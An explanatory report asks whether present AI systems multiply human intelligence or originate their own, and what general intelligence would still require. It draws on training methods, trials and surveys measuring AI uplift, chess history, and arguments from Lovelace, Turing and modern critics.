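# Does current AI multiply human capability or originate its own, and what would general intelligence still require?

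## How present AI systems are made, and the two claims in dispute

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers train it first to predict text, then to answer questions, reason and act. The leading AI systems of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable, are large language models connected to software that lets them use tools. They write programs, operate computers and prove theorems. One view is that these systems multiply the intelligence people already have and originate none, so building a machine with general intelligence would require a conceptual breakthrough.

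Whether that view is right depends a good deal on how much of these systems' results comes from what people put in and how much the machine finds by search. We can trace this with a small puzzle. If you take eggs out of a basket in twos, threes, fours, fives or sixes, one egg always remains, but if you take them out in thirteens, none remains. What is the smallest number of eggs the basket could contain? The answer is 481. An old and much-printed version uses sevens instead of thirteens, and its answer is 301.

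### Human writing and human judgement

Developers start with pre-training. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token really comes next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity to maximise as

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

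where uᵢ is the i-th token of a text U, k is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the weights. The sum rises whenever the model puts more probability on what the text actually contains. An automatic procedure works out which way to nudge each weight, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. No person picks any of the values.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published its full recipe in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and this stage of training took most of the computing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion text tokens and more than a billion images. The training data include web crawls, material from partners, users' conversations, and examples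 of office work that experienced professionals created for training.

A model that has only been pre-trained may well answer the egg puzzle with "301", because that number usually follows such text. People supplied the puzzle, the old answer and many worked examples about remainders. The machine's search found weights that capture enough of the pattern for the model to continue a sentence nobody has written before.

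AI training data is no longer all human writing. Other models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens used to pre-train the K2-Horizon models, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce some of Astra's training data. The models that generated this data had themselves learned from people, so a defender of the multiplier view can still count their output as indirectly human.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers. Many then train it on human feedback. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Anthropic describes hiring workers through data-work platforms for this kind of preference selection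 in its system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For the egg problem, such a worker would probably prefer an answer that sets out the remainders to a bare number, though a hurried one might also prefer a fluent, friendly "301". People contribute judgement at this stage, so the quality of the training signal depends on how well they spot mistakes.

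### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can judge the answers instead of a person. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks trains a model by having it try many solutions and rewarding those that pass an automatic check. For the egg problem, the check takes a few divisions.

Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and four of them reach 481. Each success scores +1 and each failure −1, so the group's average is −0.5. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt's score with that average. The four successes are 1.5 above it and the twelve failures are 0.5 below. (The full method also rescales these differences.) Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. One success may have listed the numbers one above a multiple of 60 (61, 121, 181 and so on) and divided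 each by 13. Another may have used algebra. A third may have been a lucky guess, which the check rewards as much as the others.

Sixteen attempts per task is a realistic figure. NVIDIA's developers used that number in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on work that ranged from mathematics to software engineering and office tasks. Each attempt could run up to 48,000 tokens at first and 64,000 later. The K2 Team had its model work in sandboxes, use search engines and talk with simulated users, and a verifier scored the outcome.

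In this stage people supply the problem and a way to check the answer, but the model works out how to solve it, which is why critics of the multiplier view look here first. However, if all sixteen attempts at a puzzle fail, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from it, so the training can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

Researchers disagree about how much that limit matters. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) says it is still debated whether this training teaches new abilities, and notes that habits such as backtracking and checking results already occur in models that have had no reinforcement learning. It also tests a finding by Wang and colleagues that simply starting the answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain. On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers theory and experiments to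 support the claim that the training builds chains of reasoning the original model did not have, by making the individual steps more reliable. For example, a model that gets each of five steps right half the time completes all five in about 3% of attempts, but at 90% per step it completes them in 59%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes its ability to finish is new. The two sides may be describing the same process, and they disagree partly about what should count as "new".

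A proof is much harder to check than a number, so mathematicians use proof checkers, of which Lean is the best known. A person or a program writes the statement and every step of the argument in a formal language, and the software verifies that each step follows from what came before. A formal proof about the eggs would have to show that 481 meets all six conditions and that no smaller number does. The result of the check does not depend on the proof's length or on who wrote it. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it was about 17 million lines long. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. They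 certified the statement as well as the proof, because the software cannot check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians intended. Developers can use such a checker to score attempts at problems whose solutions nobody knows.

### Use, with the weights frozen

Training also changes what a model does before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that produce a long internal chain of thought, in which they try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. On the egg puzzle, such a model might begin with the familiar 301, divide by 13, find a remainder of two, reject the number and work upwards to 481. Each time a person supplies a question and perhaps a hint, the model runs a second search, much smaller than the one in training.

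People now use agents for most demanding work. An agent is a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, passes its instructions to tools and returns the results. With a harness and a programming language, the model can, instead of reasoning about remainders, write and run a short program that tries every number from one upwards and finds 481. Although people built the tools and set the task, the model chose to write a program, and it makes hundreds of such choices in a longer job.

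A model normally retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, because developers stop adjusting the weights when they release the model. OpenAI collected its last training data for Astra no later than 6 August 2026 and released the model on 3 September. A model can still pick up a method from examples in the conversation, but as van Duijn and colleagues note, this changes none of its parameters. If it finds a method for solving egg puzzles in one conversation, it starts the next one without it. Developers partly make up for this in two ways. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes notes that the system keeps and searches during long jobs, which are stored as text outside the model. Developers may also use conversations to train a later model, subject to users' settings, which is a kind of learning that the company carries out between releases.

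### What the systems can do, and what would count as general

By December 2026 this way of building AI has produced systems that do days of skilled work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous bound of 240. These systems still have substantial gaps. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1, from the generation before Fable 5.2, "not close to substituting for" its own research scientists and engineers. It listed weakness at producing new ideas and poor strategic judgement among the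 model's failings in biology and chemistry.

This report uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. This is close to the standard Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose for Google DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and divide human cognition into ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. They suggest that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty would probably be unable to do some things most people can, even if it were brilliant at mathematics. They would also test the whole system, including its harness and built-in tools.

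Other definitions of general intelligence exist, including OpenAI's, which is based on economically valuable work, and some based on how fast a system learns. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions like the working one, arguing that human cognition is not general either. That seems right, but it does little to weaken a definition that explicitly uses human work as its standard.

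### Two claims, four positions

The view that AI only multiplies human intelligence usually arrives as a single thought, with a "so" in the middle. It contains two claims.

The multiplier claim is that present AI systems amplify human intelligence and originate none of their own. Originating here means producing an idea, method or goal that people did not supply, either directly or through the training data. One clear case of this in a present system would refute the claim.

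The new-paradigm claim is that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, a change in the basic method developers use to build and train these systems. An AGI built by the present method would refute this claim about future development, but a theorem, however original, would not.

Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI, told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. Someone who agrees, and also believes that no amount of further training of the present kind will produce that spark, holds both claims.

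One can just as consistently accept the multiplier claim and expect no new paradigm. On this view, models do lack originality, but this is one more weakness that developers will fix within the existing method, using larger models and longer reinforcement learning on more open-ended tasks.

Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, gives a reason for the opposite combination, in which a machine's originality is genuine but AGI still needs another method. He says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better than they do, whereas today's models need the whole internet. A person can agree with him and still accept that the proofs of autumn 2026 contain ideas no person supplied. A machine might be original in mathematics, where a checker can score any number of attempts, and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job in a week.

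Others think AGI needs no further breakthrough because it is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that it arrived with the first large language models, since they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI suggested, at the launch of Astra, that people will look back and place the arrival of AGI at about that time. Anyone who agrees with either view, and also thinks the systems have some ideas of their own, rejects both claims.

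So the multiplier claim leads to the new-paradigm claim only with a further premise, that the present method cannot produce origination however far developers push it. Even if today's systems originate nothing, that would not establish the premise. Someone would have to identify a feature of the method that prevents origination. Possible candidates are its dependence on human text and the need for at least one successful attempt before reinforcement learning can begin. The new-paradigm claim could also be true even if the multiplier claim is false, because frozen weights could keep a highly original system from doing work that people learn on the job.

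## What a force multiplier is, and what measurements of people using AI show

The idea that a machine could amplify a person's intelligence dates from the 1950s. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set it out in 1956 in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and an essay on designing an "intelligence-amplifier". Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possible ones. He argued that a machine could amplify selection in the same way that a crane amplifies power, where the driver supplies a little by moving a lever and the engine supplies the rest. A person would choose the test an answer has to pass, and a machine would generate candidates, at random if necessary, and keep the ones that passed. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works in roughly this way.

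Comparing AI to a crane is a poor way to argue that it only amplifies and originates nothing, because the force that lifts the load does not come from the driver's arm. Ashby hoped for machines that would solve problems their designers could not, so an amplifier in his sense could well find an answer nobody had supplied.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed dividing intellectual work between people and computers. He had timed himself at work and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. The computer would take over that part, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last ten years or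 five hundred.

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as a single system. For his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he tied a brick to a pencil and timed his handwriting to suggest how clumsier tools would change the way people develop ideas. Most modern experiments likewise measure how well the person and the tool perform together. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

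### Three formulas that fit the same number

Suppose a translator can do 10 pages a day alone and 30 with AI. Her uplift, the ratio of output with AI to output without it, is 3. Let H be the person's contribution, measured by what she would produce alone. Let A be what the AI would produce alone, and Y what the two produce together. At least three formulas fit:

Multiplier: Y = mH

Addition: Y = H + A

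Substitute: Y = max(H, A)

In the multiplier formula, m is the factor by which the tool scales up whatever she puts in, and here m = 3. In the addition formula, the software translates 20 pages by itself while she does her usual 10. In the substitute formula, max(H, A) means the larger of the two numbers. The software translates 30 pages whether or not she comes to work, and her 10 make no difference. The formulas come apart only for people whose unaided output is something other than 10:

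| Person's output alone (H) | Multiplier, m = 3 | Addition, A = 20 | Substitute, A = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 120 | 60 | 40 |

A study that compares the average results of a group given AI with those of a similar group without it cannot show whether AI multiplies human ability or substitutes for it, however large and careful the study is. A researcher has to compare people of different ability (H) or test the AI alone. If AI multiplies ability, it widens the gap between a weak translator and a strong one. If it adds the same amount to each, the gap stays the same, and if it substitutes for them, the gap closes among those who are worse than the machine.

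In real work, the same system may be a substitute when translating routine contracts and a multiplier when translating poetry. H = 0 is also hard to define in practice, since someone who speaks no foreign language and types a single request has still chosen the document. Office rules can also make a substitute look like a multiplier. If a translation agency sends nothing out without the translator's signature, then output without her is zero, even if she signs every page unread. The fact that nothing happens without a person is therefore weaker evidence for the multiplier claim than it seems.

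### The slowest step

A second piece of arithmetic explains why enormous gains on particular tasks often turn into modest gains overall. If AI speeds up a fraction p of a job by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole job is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose the translator works a ten-hour day, with eight hours spent translating and two spent talking to clients and checking. Software that translates ten times as fast cuts the eight hours to 0.8, so the day's work takes 2.8 hours and she is about 3.6 times as fast. Even software that translated instantly would leave the other two hours, so it could never make her more than 5 times as fast.

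*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which uses AI agents heavily, reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. It found that employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted new AI tools. But even a non-technical employee would need half the working week just to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), in Fortune, reported that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

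Output still depends on people where those agents are waiting for replies, and a defender of the multiplier view could cite this. However, the formula only identifies the slow part of a process, and a person can delay work without contributing to its content. Finding out whether the employees supply ideas, corrections or just permission would require reading their replies.

### Trials with software developers

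Some of the best-known measurements of uplift on real work come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own existing projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one, and recorded how long each took. Tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The 19% slowdown is an uplift of about 0.84. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

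METR began a new round in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. This time the results, published in February, suggested a speedup (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These are uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

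METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. The tasks with the highest uplift were therefore left out of the random assignment. Another developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Timing also became unreliable, since people who use agents often work on something else while the agent runs.

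METR's *Progress Report* (2026) expresses fair confidence that the newer models speed developers up materially, but it also calls this way of running trials unreliable. That confidence is based more on interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured times. METR has considered paying more for shorter experiments, giving everyone the same fixed task, or assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all their work. Assigning whole developers would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of the AI enthusiasts.

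Even a perfect version of the trial would only measure a point on the H = 10 row of the table, where all three formulas give 30. Because the developer works in both arms, the trial can measure how much faster programmers work with AI, but not what the AI would have produced by itself.

### What people report gaining

Surveys give larger estimates of AI's benefits than trials do. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent estimated that AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked three differently worded questions about how AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

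AI can speed up people's tasks more than it increases the value of their work, because some of those tasks are ones they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two weeks, but without AI would not have built one, because it mattered little to the project. So people may be right about how much faster they do today's tasks and still overstate how much more they achieve.

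METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know the earlier finding about misjudged speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group it studied. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public results for only two of them, and it judged both claims exaggerated. METR reached most participants through GitHub, academic directories and social media, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

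Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. But METR's first trial, which included that month, found that tools of that period slowed experienced developers down. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups did different work and value is not the same as speed, but they do suggest treating remembered gains with some suspicion.

Scientists report smaller savings than METR's technical workers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of 637 scientists with about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and most of that time went back into research. In a 40-hour week, this would mean doing the same work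 in about 33 hours, an uplift of 1.2.

The survey's results also fit Amdahl's law. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards steps such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told Scientific American's Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours. Checking time varies by field, because software can verify a formal proof while a predicted protein function needs laboratory testing. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

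### Whether novices or experts gain more

These studies come closest to varying H when they compare people of different skill. The early experiments mostly found that weaker workers gained more. In 2023 Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as a company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved at all. In the same year Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

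A fixed multiplier does not produce this pattern. Suppose the weaker consultants would score 100 without AI and the stronger ones 140. Gains of 43% and 17% take them to 143 and about 164, so the gap shrinks from 40 to 21. A fixed multiplier would have widened the gap, and adding the same amount to every score would have left it at 40. The consultants' results lie between addition and substitution. Part of the narrowing may come from the scoring, because a person already near the top of a marking scale has little room to rise.

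A trial in Kenya found the opposite when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse than similar owners without the mentor. A support agent can often paste in the suggested reply, but a business owner has to ask a useful question and then choose among several plausible suggestions, so the benefit depended on judgement the owner already had.

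These experiments tested models that are now several generations old. More recent evidence comes from surveys and usage records, which cannot separate the effect of skill from the effect of having a job suited to AI. Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that the time workers said they saved rose steeply with education, income and seniority. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved, while 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. By contrast, OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that usage within companies is highest among early-career staff.

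These results can be compatible. Across the economy, highly educated people are more likely to do computer work that AI can speed up, while within one office, junior staff may have more tasks they can hand over to AI. Junior staff may also use AI a lot without gaining much.

Usage data also give the multiplier view some support. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared work conversations about tasks from high-paid and low-paid occupations. In the high-paid group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much text per turn, and people took 1.53 times as many turns. If AI simply replaced people on valuable work, one would expect them to have less to do as it did more. But these figures measure how much each side wrote, and a long exchange can mean fruitful collaboration or a lot of correcting.

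### How chess programs outgrew their partners

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working as a team. In 1998, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With them, the match ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. If the computer had multiplied each player's strength by the same factor, Kasparov should have kept his lead.

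For a while, though, teams of people and programs were stronger than either alone. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any mixture of the two. Strong players with ordinary computers beat some of the best chess machines playing alone, and the winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once. They won largely because they knew how to query the programs, which positions to have them examine more deeply, and which program to trust when their answers differed. None of the three formulas describes this well, because the result was better than max(H, A) and the amateurs contributed mainly their judgement about when to trust the programs, rather than their own chess.

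Then the programs improved. By the early 2020s the leading ones had ratings around 700 points above the world champion's. On the standard rating formula, a player who is weaker by that much can expect

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017

of the points, or fewer than 2 in 100. (Programs and people mostly play in separate rating pools, so the gap is approximate.) A person who overrules such a program in an ordinary game is now far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. The players had not become worse at working with computers. A had risen past the point at which their judgement could help, and a tool that had rewarded skilled handling became a substitute.

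People may still add something in correspondence chess, where the rules allow programs and a player may have days for each move. But nearly all top-level games end in draws, so a small human contribution would be hard to detect from the results.

How far the lesson from chess applies to other work is disputable. A chess player has a fixed goal, complete rules and an undisputed result, whereas a consultant has to work out what the client needs. A defender of the multiplier claim can reasonably argue that chess leaves out deciding what is worth doing. Even so, chess is a clear case where people and machines together got the best results for years and then no longer did, although the way they worked together hadn't changed.

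### Teams compared with the better partner

Researchers have run the same comparison for many other kinds of work. A meta-analysis pools the results of separate experiments, usually by converting each result to a standardised difference. Hedges' g, the measure used here, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

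*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). Teams outperformed both partners when the person was the stronger one, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the study found losses when teams made decisions, gains when they created content, and no clear overall effect in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

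Most of the AI systems in that review were not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and is designed so that AI agents find and add new studies as they appear. It drew on 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects, with hardly any overlap with the earlier set. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Teams again did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

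Adding a competent person to a good AI system can lower its score. Take 100 yes-or-no decisions, of which the AI alone gets 90 right and the person alone gets 70 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about 3 cases, so a team that always knew which of them was right would score 97. Suppose instead that the person overrules the AI 20 times, and the AI was wrong in 5 of those cases and right in 15. The team gains 5 correct decisions and loses 15, so it scores 80. The person helps only if they are right more than half the time when they overrule an AI that is right 90% of the time. The freestyle chess amateurs had this skill, which becomes harder to exercise as the AI improves.

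In the 2026 analysis, people also gained most where the AI alone was the stronger partner, which was mainly in decisions. The gain is large compared with unaided people, but when the comparison is with the AI alone, the AI looks more like a substitute that people did not fully trust. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which suggests that how people organise the work matters a good deal. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that these patterns do not establish causes.

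There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the negative figure. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and experiments that include one may be unusual. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because when both partners' scores contain some error, using the higher one as the standard tends to set it too high. The studies differ so much that an average predicts little about any particular workplace. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and the models they test are often out of date by publication. For decisions, that delay probably makes the case for a human partner look better than it now is.

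### Handing over whole tasks

Outside experiments, people increasingly give AI an entire job and look at the result. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated when the user either gives a complete instruction, such as translating a document, or sends the output back with brief requests for changes, and it counts more collaborative exchanges as augmentation. Complete instructions alone rose from 27% to 39% of conversations, according to its 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report*. But people still seem to be involved in much of the work. For November 2025, Anthropic put augmentation at 52% and automation at 45% on its consumer products, according to the blog post *Anthropic Economic Index Reveals How AI Reshapes Work* (2026).

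Those figures describe chat, but much work has moved to agents. Anthropic compared how people produced blog posts or articles in its chat and office products and in Claude Code, its tool for running agents. The requests were similar, but the median conversation in the chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Some of the gap may exist because Claude Code attracts more technical people. But Claude also had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code when both used the same model, so a better model in Claude Code does not explain the whole gap.

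OpenAI's figures for its agent, Codex, show a similar pattern. In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the text, measured in tokens, that enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. This overstates how often people use agents, because agents write far more per request than chatbots. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that only about 17% of active users at outside organisations used Codex, up from almost none in August 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reported that Codex produced more than 85% of the average OpenAI worker's tokens.

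The tasks people delegate have also grown. The share of individual Codex users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For tasks of more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, according to *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, a blog post about OpenAI's research. These figures are estimates of the size of the tasks requested, and not every request is completed successfully.

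Someone could still do most of the thinking in a single prompt, for instance by including a carefully worked-out plan. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied what scientists and the AI each contributed, using more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When working on a specific research question, the scientists usually supplied the question or idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. When they were still looking for a direction, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate.

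## The argument that AI's intelligence is borrowed from people

A defender of the multiplier claim can argue that even when a scientist seems to get a research idea from ChatGPT, the idea came from people, because the model learned what it knows from their writing. If that is right, no study of how people use AI could refute the claim, because people made their contribution before anyone typed a prompt.

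### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. To guard against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

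Lovelace expected the engine to calculate numbers that nobody had worked out, including some too laborious for people to get right. But people had to know the series of operations. Someone using the engine on the egg puzzle would not need to know that the answer is 481, but would have to specify every step of the search. Nobody specifies the steps for a language model. It acquires its way of solving the puzzle in training, and its developers would struggle to read the steps from the weights. So Lovelace's reason does not apply to today's systems, though her conclusion might still be right for some other reason.

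The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark described the machines of her day and did not rule out one that learns. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could be programmed to imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the engine could have done so under those conditions.

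Turing also considered the objection that a machine can never do anything "really new". He asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He said that machines often surprised him, and he thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but centuries of play have not exhausted their consequences, which take skill to find.

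In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk from May 1951, Turing accepted Lovelace's remark as a fair account of how people then used computers, with a mathematician planning the whole procedure in advance. But he argued that people can give orders without knowing where the orders will lead, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something".

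A surprising result was better evidence that a machine had originated something in 1951 than it is now. The computer Turing used in Manchester held little besides the program someone had just written, so a surprising result had probably come from the machine's own computation. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so an answer that astonishes an expert may come from a forgotten paper. To show that a model has originated something, one also has to rule out the training data as its source.

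Turing expected that learning machines would not fit Lovelace's description. He proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, and predicted that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. Developers who use reinforcement learning today are in much the same position.

### The argument today

Modern writers have replaced Lovelace's point about programming with one about learning. No single author puts the argument in quite this form, but it runs roughly as follows:

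1. A large language model gets its abilities from human writing and human ratings.
2. People also supply the form of the problem, the architecture (the design of the network) and the measure of success.
3. Whatever comes from people in this way only extends what they supplied.

Therefore, the system amplifies human intelligence and originates none.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account that traces AI's intelligence to human writing. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. A market price, for example, condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number and discards nearly all the detail. A model does something similar with the text on the internet. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with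 a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues argue that these technologies would have nothing to transmit if individual people could not perceive the world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals.

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the four, borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with them, while intellect is the stock of symbols, methods and habits that intelligent people leave behind. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn it. Shalizi thinks language models offer stored intellect and no live intelligence. This view follows fairly naturally from the way pre-training works.

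The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat puts more emphasis on what people do besides writing the text. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he calls a model's dependence on human input "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt, and only one machine contribution, adjusting the model's weights. He compares giving the model credit to congratulating a marathon runner who drove to within a few feet of the finish and walked across.

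Roitblat argues that people usually do the hard part, turning a vague difficulty into a problem with definite moves and a test for success. Anyone who remembers school algebra can solve E = mc² for m, but it took Einstein to formulate the equation. Roitblat also cites a 2024 medical experiment that compared a model working alone with doctors, some of whom could consult a model. The researchers spent a lot of time refining the prompt for the model that worked alone, whereas the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. He concludes that the prompt writer supplied the extra intelligence.

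Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and the philosopher Harald Wiltsche try to explain why a system that starts from human language could not get beyond it. In Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (2026), they draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. Their account begins with perception. Someone walking round a car sees a flow of changing colours and contours, which are appearances of one object. Then the person notices a scratch, stops, and sees the car as a thing with properties, such as being red, smooth and damaged. Wiltsche and Archer say in *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world* that there is something for language to express only at this point.

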